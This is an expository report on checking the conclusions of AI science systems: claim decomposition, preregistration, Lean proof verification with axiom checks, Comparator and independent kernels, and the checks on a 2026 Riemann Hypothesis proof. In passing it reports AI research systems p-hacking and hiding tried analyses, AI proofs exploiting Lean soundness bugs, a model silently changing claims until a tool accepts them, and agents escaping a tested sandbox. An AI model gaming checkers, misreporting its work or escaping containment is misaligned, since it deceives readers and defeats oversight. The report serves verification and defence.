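# Checking the conclusions of AI science systems: formal verification, automated replication and adversarial review

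## What AI science systems produce and what can be checked

An AI science system combines AI models and software tools to carry out much or all of a research project, from the question to the written result. Most such systems run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to write text and computer code. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, The AI Scientist, in detail. It does research on machine learning, where experiments typically run entirely on a computer.

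The AI Scientist works in four phases. It first proposes ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and searches a database of published papers to drop ideas too close to existing work. In the second phase it runs experiments. The more open-ended of its two versions writes the code from scratch and works in four stages: a preliminary investigation that ends once a basic prototype works, tuning, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which test how much each component contributes. Each stage produces a branching tree of attempts, and a language model picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage. In the third phase the system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and plots and looks up papers to cite. In the fourth, an automated reviewer scores the paper. This reviewer matches conference decisions about as well as human reviewers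 match one another. The whole process usually takes from several hours to a little over 15.

Lu and colleagues submitted three of the resulting manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short of it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it under a rule set in advance.

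The workshop had a fairly low bar, accepting 70% of submissions against 32% for the main conference. The team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that Jeff Clune, one of the lead researchers, and other experts considered the accepted paper mediocre. People also chose which papers to submit. They filtered the system's output at each stage and checked that the code ran and implemented the idea, but they changed nothing in the papers.

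An average score of 6.33 applies to a whole manuscript, so readers who want to rely on the paper can't use the score to determine which of its sentences are true. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures, and a paper that reads well can contain both.

### Cheap results, expensive checks

A paper from The AI Scientist costs roughly $15 to produce, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The effort needed to read a paper has not fallen comparably.

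Journals are already under pressure. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that Springer Nature reported growth of over 30% in the same year. In one large submission system, the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. AI can't be the whole explanation, since the trouble with finding reviewers is older than the current systems, and a lower acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean less reviewing in total if the pool of reviewers has grown. But *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if output per researcher rises *k*-fold and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the time available per manuscript falls roughly as 1/*k*, so a fourfold rise in output would cut eight hours of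 scrutiny to about two.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that checking is slow because of the form of the paper. An author turns a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into prose, and every reader who wants to know whether the claims hold must reconstruct that network. Ma also doubts that better AI alone will fix the imbalance between generating and checking papers, because a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, which even a better checker must work through one at a time.

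Achim reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of peer review. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious each submission is and assigns reviewers' time accordingly. While ambitious work is hard to produce, weak researchers have little reason to imitate strong ones. Once it becomes easy, they do imitate them, and reviewers have to spend time telling the two apart. Past some threshold, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge. Achim derives this from assumptions, not measurements, but it suggests that editors need quick and reliable signs of which work is sound, as well as more reviewer time.

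AI science systems could supply some of those signs themselves by releasing records of what they did. Often they don't. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released execution traces or random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices so that a run can repeat exactly. The same share, 38%, reported any method for checking that their ideas were new. (The novelty figure is the softer of the two: a second person who re-coded a sample agreed with the first on novelty only 60% of the time, against 90% on released material.)

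### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, give a useful vocabulary for describing what a checker learns from running the code and finding that it works. They wrote with bulk output in mind, such as the more than 700 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026.

Every check involves three things. The *claim* is what the author asserts in the paper. The *artefact* is what someone runs to check the claim, such as a formal theorem, a script or a simulation. The *verdict* is the tool's output for that artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

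An AI system might claim that a drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60. The artefact is a script that compares two groups in a data file, and the verdict is p = 0.01. If the script doesn't exclude younger patients, the statistics package still computes the p-value correctly, but for a different population. A sound tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but it can't check whether the artefact matches the claim, because the claim isn't part of its input.

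This matters more when an AI writes the artefact. If acceptance by the tool is the only measure of success, the AI keeps revising until the tool accepts, and changing the claim without saying so works as well as translating it accurately. Eigner and colleagues ask for statement fidelity, meaning that the artefact states exactly what the author claims, including the numbers and conditions. An author who wants to check their own derivation also needs argument fidelity, which requires the artefact to follow the author's reasoning as well as reach the same conclusion.

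How much to trust a tool's verdict about an artefact depends on the tool's *ground of trust*, which Eigner and colleagues use to sort tools into five classes. A proof assistant relies on formal derivation, so if it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Wolfram Language and similar systems manipulate symbols exactly, so they can settle identities under stated assumptions, though a user may mistake a check of a few instances for a general result. Numerical packages such as MATLAB give numbers within a stated tolerance, which leaves cases near the tolerance in doubt. Statistical software such as R gives estimates and tests for whatever data and model it receives. A physics simulator such as COMSOL solves an approximate version of a model on a grid, but does not check whether the model and grid match those in the paper.

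A small run from the same work shows the classes side by side. The claim was that the largest value of *f*(*x*) = *x*e<sup>−*x*</sup> for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788..., at *x* = 1. The claim could mean exactly 0.37 or 0.37 after rounding, so the software split it and tested both readings. Wolfram Language and the proof assistant Lean each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the point *x* = 1 but couldn't prove that the function is nowhere larger, so its result was inconclusive. None of the tools could determine which reading the author intended.

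Eigner and colleagues checked only two claims, so their work is a demonstration rather than an evaluation, and they don't present it as more. One AI wrote the formulations for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way each time. The researchers hope that tools trusted for different reasons will fail on different cases, but they acknowledge that this is a design assumption. Independently written programs are known to fail together more often than they would by chance.

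### Four ways of checking

A *proof assistant* is a program that lets people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. Lean is the one this report mentions most often. A small part of it, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof, so a reader who trusts the kernel needn't trust whoever wrote the proof. For this reason, Ding and colleagues put proof assistants at the top of their ranking of verification signals.

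*Reproduction* means obtaining the reported result again from the original data, using either the original code or new code. It catches wrong numbers and analyses that don't match their description. If the original data are bad, a successful reproduction will repeat the resulting error.

*Replication* tests the same claim with new data or a new experiment. It is usually slower and more expensive, and it is the only one of the four that gathers new evidence about the world.

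In *adversarial review*, a person or an AI system has the task of finding a fault, whereas an ordinary peer reviewer forms an overall opinion and may never try to refute the argument. A failed search for faults is some evidence for the conclusion, but how strong it is depends on who searched and how hard.

### From one paper to a list of claims

These checks apply to individual claims, so a checker first has to split the paper into claims, and it helps to split where the evidence changes. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. A language model lists every explicit claim that can be verified on its own, and divides a statement when its parts need different evidence or could get different verdicts. The system keeps the source passage for each claim and confirms that the passage appears in the paper. *PaperTrail* (2026) requires each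 claim it extracts to make sense with little or no surrounding text.

Sorting the list into five kinds of claim helps in choosing a check. Deductive claims follow from definitions and assumptions. Computational claims report what a program outputs. Statistical claims describe a pattern in a dataset and how uncertain it is. Empirical claims go beyond the data to describe how the world behaves. Interpretive claims concern what the results mean.

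| Kind of claim | Check that suits it | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Proof assistant, or computer algebra for identities | The formal statement follows from the axioms or stated assumptions | Whether it is the author's statement, and whether the assumptions hold in reality |
| Computational | Rerunning the code with the same settings, or writing it again | The program gives the reported output | Whether the program matches the described method or the real system |
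| Statistical | Reproduction from the original data | These data and this analysis give the reported estimate | Whether the data are sound, the analysis is suitable, and how many other analyses the authors tried |
| Empirical | Replication | The effect appears again under the tested conditions | Its cause, and whether it appears elsewhere |
| Interpretive | Adversarial review | The reviewers found no fault with the effort they spent | Whether there is a fault they missed |

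Some systems already apply different checks to different kinds of claims. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes one that checks whether reported numbers match the experiment log within a tolerance, uses a language model to judge whether a cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it, and looks for overlap between method descriptions and the log. The system automatically drops claims with no stated source.

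For claims that depend on running code, Yue and colleagues add a condition that narrows the gap from claim to artefact. A completed run counts as evidence only if

(*d*<sub>o</sub>, *m*<sub>o</sub>, *θ*<sub>o</sub>) = (*d*<sub>c</sub>, *m*<sub>c</sub>, *θ*<sub>c</sub>),

where *d* is the dataset and the part of it in use, *m* the metric and how the code computes it, and *θ* the model under test, with o for the run and c for the claim. Their system also keeps "Unverified", for claims where the evidence is too thin, separate from "Flawed". A missing dataset is no reason to call a claim wrong.

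### An invented example

Here is an abstract made up for the purpose:

> We prove that, in a standard model of infection without immunity, an outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. In a simulated school of 1,000 pupils, doubling the ventilation rate cut peak infections by 31%. Among 40 schools, those with mechanical ventilation recorded fewer sick days per pupil (p = 0.02). Opening windows for ten minutes each hour keeps classroom carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. Ventilation is therefore the most effective measure against school outbreaks.

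The sentence about outbreaks dying out is deductive, and it is ambiguous in a way that matters. Write *i* for the infected share of the population, *β* for the rate of transmission and *γ* for the rate of recovery. The model is

d*i*/d*t* = *βi*(1 − *i*) − *γi*.

If "on average" refers to a population where everyone else is still healthy, each case infects *β*/*γ* others. When that ratio is below one, d*i*/d*t* is at most (*β* − *γ*)*i*, which is negative, so the infection dies out and the claim is true. But the phrase could also mean the number each case infects at the current infected share, (*β*/*γ*)(1 − *i*), and on this reading the claim is false. If *β*/*γ* = 2 and 80% of people are infected at the start, each case initially infects only 0.4 others, yet the infected share levels off at 50%. A proof assistant could settle both versions, but a carelessly prepared artefact would contain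 only the true one.

The 31% figure is a computational result. A checker needs the code, settings and random seeds, and must find out whether the figure comes from one run or an average over many. If the code doubles the size of the classrooms where the paper says it doubles the rate of air exchange, a rerun would return 31% without supporting the claim.

The abstract doesn't name the statistical test used to compare the 40 schools, so a checker might run both a standard test and a rank-based one. The statistical toolchain of Eigner and colleagues does this when the test family isn't specified. If both tests give a p-value near 0.02, the calculation is probably correct, but the checker still won't know how many outcomes the authors looked at. With twelve independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one reaches p ≤ 0.02 is 1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>, or about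 22%.

The window claim is empirical. Rerunning the original script on the original sensor readings would show only that those readings stayed below the limit. To test the claim, someone has to put sensors in other classrooms, with different numbers of pupils and in different weather. Eigner and colleagues state that their tools don't cover empirical claims that need validation against data.

The remaining claim, the conclusion, is interpretive. A reviewer can see the problem with it without software, because the abstract doesn't compare ventilation with any other measure. Schools with mechanical ventilation may also be newer or richer. Even if the other four claims passed, the conclusion wouldn't follow, so a report of "four out of five claims verified" would be accurate but wouldn't show that the unsupported claim is the one most readers will remember. Ma proposes that authors publish a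 "blueprint" beside the paper, a graph that records which claims rest on which evidence and assumptions. In this case, the graph would link the conclusion to results that can't support it.

### Freezing the list before any tool runs

Splitting a paper into claims involves choices, and a checker who makes them after seeing the verdicts can make almost anything pass. If the proof assistant rejects one version of the outbreak claim, for example, the checker can try another. Eigner and colleagues therefore freeze the list of claims, with the chosen readings, before running any tool. They write a separate formulation for each tool from the frozen wording, never from another tool's code, so that an error in one formulation doesn't spread to the others. They list both readings of a claim when one could be true and the other false. If the author turns out to have meant something else, the checker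 restates the claim and starts a new run, keeping the old one on record.

The idea is close to preregistration, the practice of publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis plans before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that this matters more with AI because an extra run costs so little that searching through many versions of an analysis can become routine and largely invisible. Trying analyses until one looks significant is known as p-hacking, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites evidence that autonomous research systems do it. It proposes committing to a procedure first, then running the confirmatory analysis on a language model released later. This reduced p-hacking in the paper's experiments but didn't remove the opportunity. For four of the six models released after the commitment,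 at least one configuration would still have produced the desired result.

A frozen list constrains the checker but not the author, who may have tried several analyses before finishing the paper, and the text may not show it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a language model judged whether AI science systems had tried several methods and reported only the best. It was right 53.5% of the time with only the paper, and 70.0% with the logs and code as well.

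## Checking a proof by machine

Mathematicians adopted proof assistants partly because human referees cannot always determine whether a very long proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of review, twelve referees said they were 99% sure of the proof, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then set up a project to check it by computer, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

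AI has since made formal proofs much quicker to write. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI agents had produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. The proof followed a known argument and was about 13 million lines long. Nobody will read that much code, so confidence in such a proof depends heavily on the program that checks it.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

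Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. As in many programming languages, every term in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type "natural number". Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a term of that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) illustrates this with a real number *ρ* and the statement *ρ* < 1. Just as *ρ* has the type "real number", a proof *h* of the statement has the type *ρ* < 1. To check a proof, Lean therefore only has to check that a term has its stated type.

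Here is a short theorem with its proof. For any two statements *p* and *q*, if "*p* and *q*" holds, then "*q* and *p*" holds.

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line contains the statement, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The other two lines are tactics, commands that transform the current goal. `intro h` assumes *p* ∧ *q* and names its proof `h`, which leaves *q* ∧ *p* as the goal. A proof of "*p* and *q*" is a pair, so the last line pairs the right half of `h`, which proves *q*, with the left half, which proves *p*. Lean then reports that no goals remain.

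Lean builds the term `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩` from these tactics. The term is a function that turns any proof of *p* ∧ *q* into a proof of *q* ∧ *p*. The kernel checks it from the inside out. `h.right` has type *q* and `h.left` has type *p*, so the pair has type *q* ∧ *p*, and the whole function has the type in the theorem's first line. If the halves were in the original order, the pair would have type *p* ∧ *q*, and Lean would reject the proof.

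Some checks also need computation. To accept a proof of 1 + 1 = 2, the kernel unfolds the definitions of the numbers and of addition until both sides are the same.

Proofs of research results usually build on theorems from Mathlib, a community library that held more than 210,000 of them by May 2025. Lean therefore needs a lot of software around the kernel. The largest part is the elaborator, which expands what a person or an AI writes into full terms. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the much smaller kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++, few enough for a person to audit, and notes that it checks whether a term matches a type without using heuristics.

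*Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that an error in Lean's elaborator or in a tactic needn't matter, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof that results. It also notes that Lean's logic is only slightly stronger than Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A mathematician who accepts ordinary set theory therefore has little extra to accept.

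### An untrusted search and a trusted check

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Proofs, too, are often easier to check than to find. The kernel checks only the finished term, so it makes no difference whether a mathematician found the proof or a language model guessed it at the thousandth attempt. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes to a lecture at MIT, say that Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics because it combines a small trusted kernel with untrusted proof terms. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which reports on a large mathematical collaboration, describes a similar approach without language models, in which outside programs searched for proofs and other code rebuilt their output as Lean proofs for the kernel to check.

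Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, work out what such a combination can and can't settle. Write *R*(*a*, *w*) for "*w* is a valid proof of the statement *a*". For any given pair, a program can decide whether *R* holds, in a number of steps with a known limit. The provable statements are those for which some *w* passes:

*Y* = {*a* : ∃*w* *R*(*a*, *w*)}.

Suppose an AI proposes candidate proofs of *a* one after another, up to a budget of *b*(*a*) attempts. The loop returns "yes" when a candidate passes and "no" if they all fail. Every "yes" is correct, because the candidate that passed is a proof of *a*.

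A "no" is much less reliable. In a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. If the loop wrongly answered "no" on only finitely many provable statements, someone could list those exceptions and correct them, and the corrected loop would be such a program. So there must be infinitely many provable statements on which the loop gives up. A better AI will find more proofs within the same budget, but it can't change this. (Factoring is easier because there are only finitely many candidates to try.)

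A proof that passes the checker can therefore settle a claim, while a failed attempt to formalise a proof is weak evidence against the claim. But only an ideal checker is certain to reject every incorrect proof. In practice, the checker is software on a physical computer, often running code that an AI wrote, and it may accept a proof that is wrong.

### From a clean build to a trusted comparison

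The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of increasingly strict checks. How strict the checks should be depends on where the proof came from. Honest authors make mistakes but don't try to get around the system, whereas malicious code is written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. An AI that keeps revising a proof until Lean accepts it can end up using a loophole, whether or not anyone intended it.

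The easiest check is to compile the project and see whether it builds without errors or warnings. A successful build means that the kernel accepted a proof of the theorem, given everything in the file and in the libraries it imports. This catches an unfinished proof of that theorem and unintentional bugs in tactics. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a project has to record the exact versions of Lean and its libraries so that other people can repeat the build. A published Lean file is only a candidate proof until someone else has built it. When OpenAI released its mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, the catalogue of Lean formalisations listed its own review status as unchecked, according to Kang and Kim.

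Lean lets an author leave a proof unfinished by marking it `sorry`. It warns about the theorem that contains the marker, but a later theorem that relies on that one can look complete in the editor. For example, an AI could prove a famous conjecture in ten lines from a lemma whose own proof is `sorry`. Searching the files for `sorry` is a reasonable start, but listing the axioms a theorem depends on is more dependable, because Lean turns every unfinished proof into an axiom.

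The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists everything that the theorem and its lemmas assume without proof. Three entries are standard:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician groups objects and treats related ones as the same, the related ones really are equal in the result.
- `Classical.choice`: from any type that has at least one element, one can pick an element.

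An entry called `sorryAx` means the proof has a gap. Any other unfamiliar name usually means the author added an axiom, and the theorem is then only as trustworthy as that axiom. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) is a good example of what a paper can report. It describes 34,034 lines of proof with no `sorry`, no added axioms, and only the three standard axioms for every theorem.

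The reader has to decide whether to accept one more entry, `Lean.trustCompiler`. It appears when a proof runs compiled code to do a long calculation and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it. This saves time, but the reader then also has to trust the Lean compiler and any library code that replaces a definition with a faster version. The manual describes this as generally trustworthy inside well-established tactics and risky elsewhere. Outside checkers can't check such proofs because they don't have access to the compiler.

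Even a clean list of axioms comes from the same Lean session that loaded the author's code, so it isn't independent of that code. A tool called lean4checker provides a somewhat more independent check. It reads the compiled files, which store every definition and proof, and replays them through the kernel from the beginning. This catches theorems that a tactic added without a proper check, and bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel. The tool assumes that the compiled files are well formed and that building them did no damage.

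That second assumption is a large one, because Lean code can do anything on a computer while it compiles. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), the instructions for checking a Lean proof about error-correcting codes, warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project could spoil the verification or destroy files. On this view, pointing to a small kernel is misleading, because the user also has to trust the large body of code around it.

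Comparator, which the manual calls the gold standard, deals with much of this objection. The checker writes the theorem in a trusted file, the challenge, and leaves out the proof. The author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, it then works as follows:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change on the computer.
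2. It exports the results as data: definitions, statements and proof terms, with no code that runs.
3. It confirms that every definition behind the challenge's statement is identical in the solution.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms on a permitted list.
5. It replays the exported solution in the kernel, outside the sandbox.

Comparing the definitions catches differences that are hard to see by eye. For example, two files can contain the same sentence about prime numbers but define "prime" differently.

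Whoever checks the proof still has to trust the challenge file and its imports, the sandbox, Comparator itself, the kernel, Lean's logic and the computer. Compiling the solution before running Comparator could let the solution alter the challenge. Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a solver can meet the formal conditions by restating the question. Comparator can't detect this, so Reservoir calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, of every solution that fills in a definition.

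The sandbox is especially important when an AI wrote the code. Kang and Kim recount how, in July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment by chaining together several unknown vulnerabilities, although OpenAI had tested and validated that environment. Those agents had the task of exploiting software, with safeguards switched off, so the case is weak evidence of how often an AI that writes proofs would try the same, but it shows that a tested sandbox can fail. A cautious checker can build the project on one machine and check the exported data on another.

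The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, made Comparator for competitions in which AI systems write proofs. Researchers now use it too. Anthropic calls it the standard validation tool, and used it to check a formalisation of a result that its AI model Claude had earlier produced about the Riemann zeta function.

### Kernel bugs and independent kernels

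Comparator still depends on the kernel being right. The serious kind of kernel error is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. In practice, it lets someone prove `False`, a statement that has no proof in a consistent system. Any statement follows from `False`, so a single soundness bug is enough, in principle, to "prove" any conjecture.

Lean has had bugs that let invalid proofs through. In 2026, AI systems designed to spot software bugs found several loopholes in Lean, which developers then fixed. In the same year, someone announced a Lean-verified disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The supposed disproof relied on a bug in Lean and stopped working once developers fixed the bug. A report of a verified proof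 should therefore include the version of Lean, and someone should rerun the check after any soundness fix.

A second kernel can reveal a bug before anyone knows to look for it. Several people and groups have written programs that follow Lean's rules without using its official kernel. One of them, nanoda, is written in Rust, and Comparator can now run it alongside the official kernel. When both run, the user has to assume only that at least one of them is correct. The Equational Theories Project used another independent checker, lean4lean, together with lean4checker. As far as its members know, this was the first such use of lean4lean.

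How much does a second kernel add? The chance that both accept a false proof is

P(*A* and *B* accept) = P(*A* accepts) × P(*B* accepts, given that *A* does).

If the kernels' bugs are unrelated, the last factor is tiny. It will be larger if the programmers misread the same rule or copied the same design. The first factor may also rise when an AI searches for anything the official kernel will accept, because the search may find the one rare input that triggers a bug. A low error rate on ordinary proofs is then little reassurance. The second kernel still helps if it doesn't share that bug, and it helps more if the AI couldn't practise against it.

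The Lean Kernel Arena lets developers look for disagreements between kernels by running them on the same set of valid and deliberately invalid proofs. It also compares their speed. Accepting an invalid proof is the dangerous failure. Rejecting a valid proof, or running out of time or memory, is a nuisance but doesn't certify anything false. A kernel that passes every test could still have a bug that none of the tests trigger.

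### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

The largest public trial of these checks came in November 2026 and involved the Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known set of trivial ones, have real part 1/2. It has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he developed with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no conventional paper. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge acknowledged that the proof used methods from outside his field that he didn't yet fully understand.

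Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof described as "verified in Lean". Xataka lists them: Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to the first three questions and no to the last in a joint statement on 21 November, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. Mint (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. They noted that the library depends directly only on Mathlib; every further library would have been something else to trust. Both organisations have an interest in Lean's reputation, but TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of other people built the library themselves and got the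 same proof file.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. The table shows the status on 22 November, according to Head Topics, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

| Check | Result | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | All 175,187 modules compiled without errors | ENTER.CO |
| Axioms | The five main theorems use only the three standard axioms | ENTER.CO |
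| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted every module | ENTER.CO |
| Official kernel, complete export | Still running | *Гипотеза Римана* |
| nanoda, complete export | Accepted in about 27 minutes 42 seconds | Head Topics |
| con-leche, complete export | Accepted in about 3 minutes 15 seconds | Head Topics |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted every module, five of them after a rerun | Head Topics |
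| Comparison of statements | Two tools matched all five main theorems to their intended statements | *Гипотеза Римана* |

The five theorems include the Riemann Hypothesis and generalised versions for a wider family of functions. For the hypothesis, Alpöge used the formal definition already in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. This meant that neither he nor Claude wrote the statement they were trying to prove. According to Xataka, Comparator was one of the tools that checked the match. Sutherland used con-leche's own comparison function.

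The running times are short for a proof of this size, though they depend on the hardware. Xataka reports that nanoda ran on 80 threads, so its 28 minutes could represent as much as 37 hours of processor time. The two programs may have had different resources, so con-leche isn't necessarily eight or nine times as fast as nanoda.

The five modules that lean4lean didn't accept at first had hit a limit on the number of computation steps. Sutherland raised the limit and ran them again, and they passed. The checker had stopped before finishing, and a higher limit lets it run longer without changing which proof steps count as valid, so this differs from trying statistical tests until one gives the desired answer. It was still right to record the first attempt, because a reader who sees only "all modules passed" can't tell whether someone changed a harmless limit or a setting that affects what the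 checker accepts.

The official kernel's replay of the complete export was among the checks still running. The kernel had already accepted each module separately, but that check depends more on the compiled files and how they fit together than a replay does, which checks the whole proof as a single piece of data. Two other programs, nanoda and con-leche, had finished replaying the export, so the missing result from the official kernel gives little reason to doubt the proof.

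Sutherland's log also covers a rebuild of the library on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO reports that the result matched the original proof file in all of its more than 61.5 billion bytes. If someone had tampered with the file after it was built, or if one computer had made a random error, the two copies would almost certainly have differed. A match can't rule out a trick in the source code, since both machines would reproduce it. The comparison of statements and the checks on the export address that possibility.

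Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was approximately zero. The evidence supports a judgement close to his, at least on whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, and nobody had to understand the argument to reach that judgement.

### One program marking another's work

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* raises the worry that having one computer check another's work is circular. Claude wrote the proof, a program accepted it, and no person followed it from beginning to end.

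The article replies that the two programs are very different. A language model produces likely text, which can be persuasive but wrong, while a kernel applies fixed rules to each step, so a persuasive explanation doesn't affect its result. When one language model reviews another's paper, both may have learned the same error from similar training data. Lean's kernel isn't trained on data, so it can't share that kind of error, but it can have programming errors, and an AI may find them.

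According to the article, the kernel has also been written in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. That seems reasonable, but the versions aren't fully independent, because they all follow the same logical rules. If those rules allowed a contradiction, every correct implementation would accept it. The checkers also worked from the same kind of export. If the export program garbled a proof but the result still passed and had the right statement, it would be a valid proof of that statement, though not the one the author wrote. The export program could do real harm only by changing the statement or the definitions behind it, which is why the comparison with a trusted challenge matters so much.

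A stronger reply is to prove that a checker works. According to the joint statement, as Mint reports it, con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, and both were among the programs that examined Alpöge's library. ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof too, but Mint's account of the statement names only those two. With a checker like this, a reader doesn't have to rely on testing to have found all the bugs. The statement offers these proofs as an answer to concerns about flaws in Lean's underlying logic, as well as in one implementation of it.

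Even so, proving a checker correct requires assumptions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Proving that a checker never accepts a false statement therefore requires assuming something stronger than the checker's own rules. Mathematicians routinely make such assumptions, and few would expect them to lead to a contradiction. The proof also covers only the checker's code, which a compiler still has to translate correctly and a processor has to run correctly.

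These replies still require trust, but only in a few things that people can examine separately. For the Riemann Hypothesis proof to be wrong while its formal statement is right, the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche would all have to accept the same invalid argument, and con-leche would have to do so despite its correctness proof. A flaw in their shared logic or a coincidence of bugs could cause this, but both are much less likely than an ordinary error in a long proof that only human referees have read.

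## Checking that the formal statement is the intended claim

A kernel can check a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what the author intended, or whether the proof follows the argument in the author's paper. Someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true needs the right formal statement and a valid proof of it, even if the proof looks nothing like the paper. The written argument also has to be right for readers who want to reuse one of the paper's lemmas or learn its method.

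According to Eigner and colleagues, a formal theorem has statement fidelity if it keeps the claim's objects, its hypotheses, the order of its quantifiers, and its conclusion, including every number. The order of quantifiers matters because it is true that for every whole number there is a larger one, but false that there is a whole number larger than all the others. Everything the claim mentions must also exist and be well defined. Argument fidelity also requires the proof to follow the author's argument.

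Autoformalisation is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by AI. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that people use the word for two tasks. In the first, the theorem already has a correct formal statement, and the AI only has to turn the written proof into one that Lean accepts. The AI can find an accepted proof without translating the written one. In the second, the AI has to translate a whole text, including its definitions, statements and proofs, without changing their meaning.

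### What an AI does when it only has to compile

An AI that has to produce an accepted proof typically uses the author's proof as a guide and revises its own version until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't check the AI's version against the author's reasoning, so the AI can succeed by repairing a mistake or switching to another argument. If the author's proof is wrong, a faithful translation should never pass, and the AI can finish only by departing from that proof.

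Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of a valid formal proof that doesn't match the argument it was meant to formalise. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and treats both factors as non-negative. The factorisation is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. They gave this proof to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A user who noticed only that the code compiled might conclude that their own proof was correct.

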